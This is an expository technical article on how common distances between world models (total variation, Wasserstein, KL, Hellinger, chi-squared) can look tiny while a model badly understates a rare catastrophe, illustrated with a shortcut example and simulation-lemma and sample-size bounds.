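# Rare catastrophes and the distances used to compare world models

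## World models, distances and the cost of a missed catastrophe

A world model is a learned probability distribution over what happens next, given the current situation and the action an agent takes. An agent can use it to test a plan before trying it in the world. Researchers usually report the quality of a world model as a distance, which is zero when the model's predictions match reality and grows as they differ more from it. A rare catastrophe is a very unlikely outcome that is harmful enough to still matter to the expected harm. A model can get the probability of such an outcome wrong by a factor of a thousand and still be very close to reality by several commonly used distances.

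Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of object now called "world models", including predictors of future video, interactive neural simulators and generators of synthetic training data. The older, narrower sense of the term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act with the help of a predictive model. There, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world model is often just a learned transition function and a reward predictor. The narrow sense is the relevant one here because it concerns what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way.

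Errors in such a model matter more than they used to, because some agents now learn almost entirely inside one. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, in which a learned dynamics model generates imagined sequences of events (rollouts), a learned reward model scores them, and the agent updates its behaviour without interacting with the real environment. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) notes that developers fit world models by maximum likelihood, so standard generative metrics such as likelihood should in principle apply, but warns that metrics of perceptual quality may not reflect how useful a model is for planning.

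### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a cost c(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later costs. (Most of the literature writes rewards where this account writes costs. A cost is a negative reward, and nothing else changes.) A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected cost is the average, over everything that might happen, of the discounted sum

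c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + …

A world model replaces T with an estimate T̂. The expected-cost gap is the difference between a policy's expected cost in reality and its expected cost in the model.

This gap can be worked out from single steps, without comparing whole futures. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for learning a policy from a fixed dataset, does this with a "telescoping lemma". For each step the policy takes in the model, the lemma uses the true expected cost of continuing from the next state, averaged over the next states the model predicts, minus the same cost averaged over the next states that would occur in reality. The expected-cost gap is exactly γ times the discounted sum of these differences, averaged over the path the policy follows in the model. Since each difference is between two averages of one function, the question becomes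 how large it can be when T and T̂ are close.

### The shortcut example

A one-step example shows the problem. Suppose an agent can take a safe road or a shortcut that saves 10. On the shortcut, a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 occurs with probability 1 in 10,000. In the agent's world model, that probability is 1 in 10 million, and everything else is correct.

The true expected cost of the shortcut is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100. In the model it is 0.1, a gap of 99.9. An agent that trusts the model expects to come out 9.9 ahead, so it takes the shortcut and actually loses 90 on average each time. The shortcut breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The true probability is ten times that threshold, and the model's is one hundredth of it. Yet for every event on the shortcut, the model's probability differs from the true one by less than 0.0001.

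The direction of the error also matters. If the model had overestimated the danger, the agent would have kept to the safe road and lost nothing. Yu and colleagues (2026) describe this asymmetry as an established phenomenon in model-based reinforcement learning. They explain that planners and optimisers favour the regions where a model is overoptimistic, so better average accuracy does not prevent catastrophic failures at the points they choose. If an agent has a hundred otherwise similar routes and its model underestimates the danger on one of them, it will tend to choose that route. The model's error averaged over all hundred routes is then a hundredth of its error on the route the agent chooses.

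### Which costs a distance covers

Many distances between distributions have the same structure. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, give the general definition of an integral probability metric. Pick a class F of functions on the outcomes. The distance between P and Q is then the largest difference between the average of f under P and its average under Q, for any f in F:

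D(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |

If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation, the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. If F contains all functions that are Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that their values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes, the result is the Wasserstein distance. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) sets out this form of the Wasserstein distance in a review of ten such measures.

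Under what can be called the dual-class rule, a distance defined by a class of cost functions bounds the gap in expected cost between two world models for every function in that class. If a cost function is K times a member of the class, the gap is at most K times the distance. The distance gives no bound for a cost function that is not a multiple of any member.

The constant K accounts for the stakes. In the shortcut example, costs range from 0 to 1,000,000, so K for total variation is 1,000,000. Multiplying K by the total variation of 0.0000999 gives 99.9, which is exactly the gap, so the bound could not be tighter in this case. But an evaluation would report 0.0000999, and readers would find that alarming only if they knew to multiply it by 1,000,000.

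The constants get larger over many steps. In *MOPO*, the constant for bounded costs is the largest single-step cost divided by 1 − γ. If that cost is 1,000,000 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 100 million. (The method's function class runs from −1 to 1, which makes its "total variation" twice the quantity defined above. Both conventions are common.) For the Wasserstein distance, the constant is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's value function, which measures how steeply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. Yu, Thomas and their co-authors prefer the bounded version because they consider boundedness a mild assumption and the Lipschitz assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting.

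Lipschitz-type bounds can also be very loose. Timor and colleagues derived one with separate terms for errors in the dynamics and in the reward, and it held on all 525 configurations they tested. It overstated the real gap by a median factor of about 29 on a family of standard control problems and about 286 on synthetic ones. Both benchmarks had deterministic dynamics, so the test involved no rare events of the kind that matters here.

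Total variation has a different kind of looseness when the event is rare. Suppose a model gives the catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 million, and all anyone knows about the model's accuracy is that its total variation from reality is at most 0.05. The true probability could then be anything up to 0.0500001, and the true expected cost of the shortcut anything up to about 50,000. Kulynych and Asoodeh say that such bounds are loose or vacuous for rare events and safety failures because they compress a whole comparison into a single worst-case number. They propose instead keeping a curve that gives, for each expected value under one distribution, the highest possible expected value under the other. In the shortcut example, the curve maps the modelled probability of 1 in 10 million to exactly 1 in 10,000, because near zero it follows the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference.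 But someone has to know or estimate that ratio first, which is the hard part when nobody has seen the catastrophe. The curve also offers no improvement for Lipschitz functions.

A bound on the gap also limits the loss from acting on the model, though the limit is twice as large. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, cite the standard result that if the total variation is at most ε and utility is bounded by 1, an agent acting on the model loses at most 2ε in expected utility. The bound doubles because the agent may misjudge both the action it takes and the one it should have taken. Scaled up to the shortcut, the bound allows a loss of about 200, while the actual loss is 90.

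All this assumes that the stakes are bounded. If they aren't, no finite K exists for total variation, and sometimes an agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies at all. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) gives the example of an agent with an unbounded, computable utility function over its perceptions and a Solomonoff-type prior, which spreads probability over all computable environments. The simplest fix he offers is to bound the utility function.

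### The test sequence

Whether the distance in the shortcut example counts as small depends on the units, so a sequence of examples gives a sharper test. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, suppose a catastrophe of cost n has true probability 1/n and modelled probability 1/n². The true expected cost is always 1 and the modelled expected cost is 1/n, so the gap between them is 1 − 1/n.

| Cost n | True probability | Modelled probability | Difference in probability | Expected-cost gap |
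|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

In what follows, a distance *vanishes* on a rare catastrophe if it tends to 0 along this sequence while the gap tends to 1. No fixed threshold for such a distance, however small, can guarantee that the gap is below one half whatever the stakes. Total variation and the KL divergence (the average log of the ratio between true and modelled probability) both vanish. The largest log ratio grows without limit, and the Wasserstein distance equals the gap if the distance between outcomes is defined as their difference in cost.

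The example depends on the cost rising with n. For any single bounded cost function fixed in advance, the gap does go to zero when the total variation does. This is the dual-class rule again. The guarantee exists, but its constant depends on the stakes, and the constant needed for the sequence eventually exceeds any chosen beforehand.

Probability theorists have long used a close relative of this sequence for a different purpose, to show that distributions can converge in one sense but not in another. In *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, Madras and Sezer (2010) put probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on 0. As n grows, these distributions converge to the point mass at 0 in total variation but not in the Wasserstein distance. Gibbs and Su credit the same example to Dudley and note that the Wasserstein distance to the point mass equals 1 for every n. If the point mass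 is taken as the world model, this is the test sequence with the catastrophe left out of the model.

### Too little probability, or none

A model can therefore fail by giving the catastrophe too little probability, as in the shortcut example, or by giving it none, so that the catastrophe lies outside the model's support (the set of outcomes with positive probability). If the model's probability fell from 1 in 10 million to zero, the expected-cost gap would rise only from 99.9 to 100. The KL divergence of reality from the model would jump from a small number to infinity, because a positive probability divided by zero is treated as infinite by convention.

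Under Bayes' rule, new evidence can raise a probability of 1 in 10 million but not a probability of zero. This difference may hardly affect an agent that trains on imagined rollouts, though, because a million imagined trips along the shortcut would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of including a catastrophe. The agent would usually train on the same experience as it would with a model that gave the catastrophe zero probability.

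Competence at ordinary tasks is little protection against either failure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, and prove that one can extract such a model from any agent that succeeds reliably enough at goals made of many sub-goals in sequence. For a transition of true probability P, an agent with failure rate δ and goals up to n sub-goals deep, the error is at most

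√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

This is an absolute error. They point out that the relative error can become very large when P is small, so the agent may not have to learn some low-probability transitions. For the shortcut, with P = 1/10,000, goals 100 deep and an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate, the permitted error is about 0.0014, fourteen times P. The theorem rules out a modelled probability of zero only when goals are at least about 20,000 sub-goals deep. A follow-up, *World Models in Pieces* (2026), notes that general results of this kind do not directly identify which transitions an agent models accurately, and looks for guarantees that apply to individual transitions.

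### De Blanc's meteorite

Peter de Blanc's internet forum post *Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality* (2009) is an early discussion of the mismatch between distances and stakes. He put the chance of a meteorite striking his apartment the next day at about 10⁻¹⁸ and asked whether 0 or 1/2 was the better approximation. KL divergence favors 1/2, because the divergence is about one bit for 1/2 and infinite for 0. For practical purposes 0 is better, since believing 1/2 would mean moving all his belongings out.

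A commenter replied that the KL divergence "embodies a particular, implicit utility function", one that is often wrong. Another said that this function suits someone who wants the shortest possible encoding of what happened. Jewson and colleagues later made a similar complaint within statistics. They argue that fitting a model by KL puts great weight on the tails, while many real losses are bounded and depend mostly on ordinary cases, as when a treatment regime has to work for most patients.

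De Blanc's verdict in favour of 0 depends on the stakes, however, and a third commenter worked out how. Suppose a shield against the meteorite costs S, the strike costs M, and the strike has probability p. Rounding p down to 0 is the better approximation as long as M is below S/p, and above that 1/2 is better. For the meteorite, M would have to be more than 10¹⁸ times S before 1/2 was better. On the shortcut, the "shield" is the safe road, which costs 10, and p is 1 in 10,000, so the threshold is 100,000. The catastrophe costs ten times that, so an agent that believed 1/2 would correctly take the safe road, while one that believed 0 would take the shortcut. Measured by KL, 0 is infinitely far from the truth, but the model's 1 in 10 million is more than a thousand times closer to the truth than 1/2 is, and an agent that believes 1 in 10 million also takes the shortcut.

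## Total variation and the guarantees built on it

Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any event A, also equals half the sum of their differences over single outcomes x:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of | P(A) − Q(A) | = ½ Σ | P(x) − Q(x) |

The two expressions are equal because the best choice of A is the set of outcomes that are more likely under P. Both distributions add up to 1, so P's surplus on those outcomes equals its shortfall on the others. The sum counts both, and the factor of one half corrects for this. Without that factor, the sum is the L1 distance.

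On the shortcut, the probabilities of a catastrophe and of a safe arrival each differ by 0.0000999 between reality and the model. The L1 distance is therefore 0.0001998, and the total variation is half that, or about 0.0001. This is so small that seeing how one trip ended barely helps anyone tell whether reality or the model produced it. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which here is about 0.50005.

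On the test sequence the total variation is 1/n − 1/n², or about one in a million when the catastrophe costs a million.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma uses the single-step distance between two models to bound the gap in their expected costs over many steps. According to Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. Researchers now also use it to evaluate policies from fixed datasets.

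Fix a policy, and let a be the action it takes in state s. Let V(s) be its expected discounted cost from s onward in reality and V̂(s) the same quantity in the model, with both always between 0 and V_max. Let TV stand for the largest total variation between T and T̂ at any state and action. Each value is the cost of the current step plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V(s) = c(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

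V̂(s) = c(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)

Now subtract the second line from the first, and add and subtract γ Σ T̂ V on the right:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (T − T̂) V(s′) + γ Σ T̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

The first sum is the effect of one wrong prediction. It compares two averages of a function with values between 0 and V_max, so by the dual-class rule it is at most TV × V_max. The second sum is an average of the value errors at the next states, so it is no larger than Δ, the largest value error at any state. Hence

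Δ ≤ γ × TV × V_max + γ × Δ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γ × TV × V_max / (1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, 100 when γ = 0.99. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) states the lemma in the same form, with an extra 2 in the denominator because it measures the one-step error by L1 distance. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) extends the lemma to constraint costs, which a safe agent has to keep below a limit, so a designer who treats the catastrophe as a safety constraint instead of part of the objective gets the same kind of guarantee.

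With γ = 0.99, a maximum value V_max of 1,000,000 and a total variation of 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 / 0.01 = 9,900. To guarantee a value error below 1, the total variation has to be about 10⁻⁸ or less. This V_max assumes that the catastrophe can happen only once. If it could recur at every step, V_max would be 100,000,000 and the bound would be 990,000.

### How tight the lemma is

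The bound of 9,900 is close to the true gap. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut at every step until a catastrophe ends its trips, and incurs the cost of 1,000,000 one step later. Ignoring the savings, the expected discounted cost is about 9,803 in reality and 9.9 in the model, a gap of 9,793. With the exact total variation of 0.0000999, the lemma gives a bound of 9,890.

Lobel and Parr found the best possible bound. Their complaint about the usual proof is that it adds a fresh error of TV at every step without limit, so after enough steps it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which is 1 − TV after one step and at least (1 − TV)ᵗ after t steps. When the model has the single-step costs right, their bound is equivalent to

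Δ ≤ γ × TV × V_max / (1 − γ + γ × TV)

The new bound is much tighter for large errors. At a total variation of 0.05, the old bound is 4.95 million, about five times the largest possible value, and the new one is 832,000. At 0.0001, the old bound is 9,900 and the new one is 9,803. Lobel and Parr describe existing bounds as "quite loose", and vacuous for large discount factors, but they prove that the original lemma is the tightest possible linear approximation as the errors go to zero. Nobody can therefore improve its dependence on the horizon for small errors without further assumptions.

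The example that proves the simulation lemma's bound is tight involves a rare, irreversible loss. One decision process stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. The other is identical except that each step has a small chance of moving it permanently to a state that gives no reward. This kind of loss is the lemma's worst case, and the bound accounts for it in full.

### From data to total variation

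Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a world model, picks from a class M of candidate models the one that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. The standard guarantee for this method runs through another measure, the squared Hellinger distance:

H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

(Some papers halve it.) *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. On n independent samples, a wrong model has a likelihood at least as high as the true model's with probability at most (1 − H²/2)ⁿ, which is below exp(−nH²/2). With |M| candidates, the chance that any model beyond a given distance does so is at most |M| times this. Setting that product equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

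H² ≤ 2 log(|M|/δ) / n

Squared total variation is never larger than H², so the same bound holds for it. *FLAMBE* (2020) applies the result to learning representations for reinforcement learning, and proves a version for data collected by an agent, where each sample may depend on earlier ones. This version bounds the squared total variation averaged over the situations in the data.

Suppose log(|M|/δ) = 10, which corresponds to about 220 candidate models and a 1 in 100 chance of failure. A total variation of 10⁻⁸ has a square of 10⁻¹⁶, so the guarantee needs n = 20/10⁻¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁷ transitions. An agent collecting a million transitions per second would need more than 6,000 years. Raising the stakes increases n much more than enlarging the model class does, because n grows with the square of V_max but only with the logarithm of |M|.

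All this assumes that the true dynamics are in the model class. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives a bound that holds even if they are not, but it includes a second term, 2 log(1 + χ²), that does not shrink with more data. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the truth from the best model in the class, the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x). If that model gives the shortcut's catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 million, the term is about 0.19, roughly two thousand times the actual squared Hellinger distance. If every model in the class gives the catastrophe zero probability, the term is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

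When the model class is restricted, maximum likelihood can also favour a model that leads to bad decisions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, construct a case in which an agent chooses between two programs. Each run produces one bit that records success, followed by ten irrelevant bits, and the model must use a single rate of 1s for all eleven. The better program succeeds 80% of the time and the worse one 30%, but the irrelevant bits are mostly 0 for the better program and mostly 1 for the worse. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates a rate of about 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse, and the agent picks the worse program every time. A catastrophe that is one outcome among thousands can likewise have too little influence on the fitted model.

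### Rewards between 0 and 1

The bounds so far include V_max, which shows how large a catastrophe can be. Much of the theory scales rewards or values to a fixed range, so V_max no longer appears. Lee and colleagues take rewards between 0 and 1 and bound the error from simulating H stages by the smaller of 1 and H × ε, where ε is the worst one-stage total variation. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. The value functions in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) have the same range.

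Capping the total reward at 1 makes sense because it puts short and long problems on one scale. Wang and colleagues point out that capping the total, rather than each step at 1/H, also allows for rewards that arrive all at once. In Lee and colleagues' application, the rewards are normalised test scores, which naturally range from 0 to 1. The convention also loses nothing mathematically, since multiplying restores the original scale.

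But a reader who sees only ε has no reason to convert it back to the original scale. Dividing all costs in the shortcut example by 1,000,000 turns the shortcut's true expected cost of 100 into 0.0001 and the safe road's cost of 10 into 0.00001. A guarantee of coming within ε = 0.01 of the best policy sounds accurate, but either road would satisfy it, as would a road with an original expected cost of 10,000. To separate the shortcut from the safe road, ε has to be below 0.00009. On the test sequence, dividing by n turns a gap that tends to 1 into (1 − 1/n)/n, which equals the total variation and tends to 0.

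Describing a sample size as "polynomial in 1/ε" obscures how much the same factor increases it. *FLAMBE* gives a bound that grows as 1/ε³ for a special type of representation and a general bound that grows as 1/ε¹⁰. If rescaling makes the required ε a million times smaller, the first bound grows by a factor of 10¹⁸ and the second by 10⁶⁰. These are upper limits on the data needed, and a practical learner may need far less, but they can't assure us about a catastrophe of that size.

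*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) is an exception because it keeps the largest single-step reward, R_max, in the formula. Its bound on the average value gap multiplies a square root of likelihood-based error by γR_max/(1 − γ)^(3/2). For R_max = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 990 million, so readers can see that a small error may still allow a large value gap.

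### Averaging over the training data

The simulation lemma requires a bound on the largest total variation distance between the model and the true environment at any state and action. Maximum likelihood training controls only an average over the training data, and that average can be small even if the model misses a catastrophe at a state and action that rarely appear in the data.

With 20 million transitions and log(|M|/δ) = 10 again, the mean squared total variation is at most one in a million, for a typical error of 0.001. But if the shortcut accounts for 1 in 10,000 of those transitions, all of the permitted error could fall on it. Its squared total variation could then be as large as 0.01, which means a total variation of 0.1, enough to misjudge the expected cost of the shortcut by 100,000. If the shortcut never appears in the data, the bound on the average doesn't limit the error there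 at all. Since planners tend to seek out such errors, Dann and colleagues make this their main objection to likelihood training, and they propose training the model against the policies that would exploit it.

Theorists usually handle this problem with a coverage coefficient, which measures how much larger a model's error can be along a given policy's path than on the data. In Wang and colleagues' version, if the policy that gathered the data reaches every state and action with probability at least ρ at each step, the coefficient is at most 2/ρ once there are enough data. A shortcut with ρ = 1/10,000 can raise it to 20,000. *FLAMBE* instead has the agent explore, so that no other policy reaches any part of the environment far more often than the data do. That is sensible in a simulator but risky where the unexplored part may contain a real catastrophe. Coverage also concerns only states and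 actions, not outcomes, so the data can include 2,000 trips along the shortcut and still, more often than not, contain no catastrophe.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example of missing coverage in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot-machine arms, and its dataset contains only pulls of the first. When they fitted a set of models to these data, the models' predictions were similar for the first arm but varied widely for the second, with an estimated uncertainty about ten times larger. A sufficiently cautious agent always stayed with the first arm. An agent that averaged over the models tried the second arm at test time, lost a little when it was worse and gained a lot when it was better. They take this as evidence against routine caution, which is right for their bandit because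 each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 and a bad trial loses at most 1, whereas a single bad trial on the shortcut loses 1,000,000.

### Hellinger distance and second-order bounds

Defenders of the standard theory have a good reply to the figure of 2 × 10¹⁷. *FLAMBE* notes that its proof establishes convergence in squared Hellinger distance, from which the total variation result follows. That last step loses most of the information when the event is rare. Hellinger distance uses the square roots of probabilities, which enlarges small ones, so 0.0001 becomes 0.01 and 0.0000001 becomes about 0.0003. The squared Hellinger distance on the shortcut is therefore about 0.000094, nearly the same as the total variation. But if we know only this number and that total variation is at most the Hellinger distance H, we can conclude only that total variation is at most 0.0097, almost a hundred times its true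 value.

Second-order bounds avoid the waste by using the variance of the outcome. Wang and colleagues build on a lemma for two distributions f and g of a quantity between 0 and 1:

| E_f[x] − E_g[x] | ≤ 4 √( Var_f × D ) + 5 D

Here D is the triangular discrimination, the sum of (f(x) − g(x))²/(f(x) + g(x)), which equals the squared Hellinger distance up to a constant factor. A rare event has a small variance on this scale, about equal to its probability, so both terms on the right are small. For the shortcut, after multiplying back by 1,000,000, the lemma bounds the expected-cost gap by about 900. The bound obtained through H is 9,700, and the true gap is 99.9.

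The advantage grows with the stakes, as the test sequence shows:

| Cost n | Expected-cost gap | Bound from n × H | Second-order bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 99 | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 999 | 9.0 |

The squared Hellinger distance still goes to zero along the sequence, so on its own it is no more informative about the catastrophe than total variation. The second-order bound, once scaled by the stakes, stays within a constant factor of the gap.

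A related inequality in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) is convenient for checking whether a model's optimism could be justified. For a cost between 0 and B, it says that

true expected cost ≤ 3 × modelled expected cost + 4 × B × H²

Suppose a model fitted by maximum likelihood puts the shortcut's expected cost at 0.1, and we want enough trips along the shortcut to guarantee that the true expected cost is below 10, the cost of the safe road. With log(|M|/δ) = 10, this inequality requires about 8 million trips, while the bound obtained through total variation requires about 200 billion. Even 8 million is more than should be needed, since at the true probability the catastrophe would have happened about 800 times by then.

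For whole policies, Wang and colleagues analyse an algorithm that keeps every model whose likelihood is close to the best and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. With K recorded episodes, its shortfall against any chosen comparison policy is at most of order

√( C × Var × log(|M|/δ) / K ) + C × log(|M|/δ) / K

where Var is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward and C its coverage coefficient. If the comparison is the safe road, whose cost never varies, the first term disappears. Ignoring constant factors, a shortfall below 1 in the original units then takes about 10 million × C episodes, where a bound that ignored the variance would need 10 trillion × C. C here refers only to the safe road, so the data need not cover the shortcut. What protects the agent is that the true model is among those it plans against, and this again depends on having a class that contains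 the catastrophe.

The number of steps does not appear in the formula. This is consistent with Lobel and Parr because the two results start from different assumptions. The simulation lemma assumes a fixed error per step, so more steps mean more error. Wang and colleagues fix the number of episodes and assume that the dynamics are the same at every step, so a longer episode also supplies more data about them, which cancels the added error.

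Such bounds can be improved only so far. Li and colleagues study agents that learn by imitating an expert, and list lower bounds on the number of demonstrations needed. These bounds grow as the variance of the expert's total reward divided by ε². The cost of a single trip on the shortcut has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10,000, so its variance is about 10⁸. For an expert with that much variance and ε = 1 in the original units, the lower bound is of the order of 100 million demonstrations. On the test sequence the variance is n − 1, so for a fixed accuracy the amount of data grows in proportion to the stakes, whereas the amount given by the total variation argument grows with the square of the stakes.

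## KL divergence, Rényi divergence and log-ratio distance

Total variation subtracts one probability from another, so a thousandfold error about a rare event can add as little as 0.0001 to it. A second family of measures divides one probability by the other and combines the ratios for all outcomes into a single number. On the shortcut, the true probability of a catastrophe is 1,000 times the modelled one, while the ratio for a safe arrival is almost 1. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, weighted by probability, so a rare outcome contributes little. Log-ratio distance uses only the most extreme ratio, and the Rényi divergences fall between these two.

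### KL divergence in both directions

Write P for reality and Q for the model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence of reality from the model is the average log ratio under P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, because the average is then over what the model expects to happen. On the shortcut, the first term of each sum is for a catastrophe and the second for a safe arrival:

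KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ 0.00069 − 0.00010 = 0.00059

KL(Q ‖ P) ≈ −0.0000007 + 0.0000999 ≈ 0.0001

The catastrophe accounts for all of KL(P ‖ Q) but almost none of KL(Q ‖ P), because the model gives it very little probability. If that probability were zero, KL(P ‖ Q) would be infinite, while KL(Q ‖ P) would still be about 0.0001.

Training a world model by maximum likelihood, or equivalently by log loss, minimises KL(P ‖ Q). The log loss of a prediction is −ln Q(x), where x is what actually happened. Its average over outcomes drawn from P equals the entropy of P, which is the same for every model, plus KL(P ‖ Q). On the shortcut, the average loss per trip is 0.00161 nats for the model and 0.00102 for a perfect one. The model has a higher loss than the perfect model only on trips that end in catastrophe, where its loss is 16.1 and the perfect model's is 9.2. On all other trips its loss is slightly lower,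 because it gives safe arrival a higher probability. So on a set of test trips without a catastrophe, the model that understates the danger has a lower loss than the perfect model, and a model that gives catastrophe zero probability has the lowest loss of all.

### From KL divergence to expected cost

Pinsker's inequality converts KL into total variation:

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 )

Pinsker's inequality works with either direction of KL. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states it for the L1 distance, so the constant there looks different. For the shortcut, it bounds the total variation by 0.017 using KL(P ‖ Q) and by 0.007 using KL(Q ‖ P), while the true value is 0.0001. Multiplying by the stakes of 1,000,000 gives bounds of about 17,200 and 7,000 on an expected-cost gap of 99.9. On the test sequence, the bound gets looser as the stakes rise. When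 the catastrophe costs 1,000,000, the actual gap is almost exactly 1, but the inequality applied to KL(P ‖ Q) gives a bound of about 2,500.

The Donsker-Varadhan formula makes much better use of the same number. For any bounded function f of the outcome,

ln E_Q[ exp(f) ] = max over R of { E_R[f] − KL(R ‖ Q) }

where R ranges over all distributions. To see why, multiply each Q(x) by exp(f(x)) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This reweighted distribution attains the maximum, and any other R falls short of it by exactly the KL divergence of R from it. Now let f be β times the cost, for some positive β, take R to be reality, and divide by β:

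E_P[cost] ≤ (1/β) ln E_Q[ exp(β × cost) ] + KL(P ‖ Q) / β

The first term on the right is the entropic risk of the cost in the model, which is also an objective in risk-sensitive control. The inequality holds for every β, so we can pick the β that gives the lowest bound. On the shortcut, β = 1/1,000,000 gives a bound of 591. The best β, about 6.9/1,000,000, gives 100, which equals the true expected cost. The bound is also exact at every point of the test sequence.

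This holds even though KL tends to zero on the test sequence, because the stakes enter through the exponential term and the divergence doesn't have to reflect them. The divergence must still be very small. To guarantee that the shortcut's true expected cost is below 10, one would have to know that KL(P ‖ Q) is at most about 0.000036 nats. With Pinsker's inequality, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats.

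### Costs with heavy tails

The bound on expected cost is useful only if E_Q[exp(β × cost)] is finite for some positive β. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, build this condition into the class of functions they study. Bounded costs satisfy the condition, but heavy-tailed costs do not, because the probabilities of their extreme values fall more slowly than any exponential. The bound is then infinite whatever the KL divergence.

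This condition cannot be dropped. Suppose that in the model the cost exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1, so the expected cost is 2. Reality matches the model, except that 1 time in 10,000 the cost is drawn only from the part of the distribution above 100 million. The average cost in that part is 200 million, so the true expected cost is about 20,000. The model gives that part a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, so the divergence on those occasions is ln(10¹⁶), or about 37 nats. Because they occur only 1 time in 10,000, KL(P ‖ Q) is still below 0.004 nats. Raising the threshold while making those occasions rarer can bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero and raise the expected cost without limit.

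Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, prove a more general version. They wanted safe estimates of quantities such as the wind speed that New York exceeds once in 1,000 years, given 200 years of records. They found that for common models, including the exponential, the distributions within any fixed KL divergence, however small, typically include some with infinite mean or variance. They call these worst cases "neither useful nor interesting". According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), if the model's tail falls like a power of x, the largest probability of a cost above x within a given KL divergence falls only like 1/ln x. In the example with tail 1/x², the model gives a cost above 1,000,000 a probability of 1 in a trillion, but a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a true probability of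 about 1 in 2,000.

The same weakness matters in reward learning, where a KL penalty often limits how far a policy can move from a trusted one.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

Squaring the ratios gives the rare outcome more weight. The chi-squared divergence, which appeared earlier in a bound for imperfect model classes, does this:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

On the shortcut it is 0.0998, about 170 times KL(P ‖ Q). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it also bounds the expected-cost gap:

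| E_P[cost] − E_Q[cost] | ≤ √( χ² × Var_Q(cost) )

The cost has a standard deviation of about 316 in the model, and multiplying this by the square root of 0.0998 gives 99.9, which is exactly the gap. The condition is milder than the one for KL because the cost needs only a finite variance in the model rather than a finite exponential moment.

The bound is still loose when χ² is moderate and the modelled probability is very small. With χ² = 0.01 and a modelled probability of 1 in 10 million, it allows the true probability to be about 300 times higher. Dupuis and colleagues also call the Cramér-Rao inequality, a version of this bound for very small changes in a model's parameters, "rather useless" for rare events, because the relative change it permits grows as one over the square root of the event's probability.

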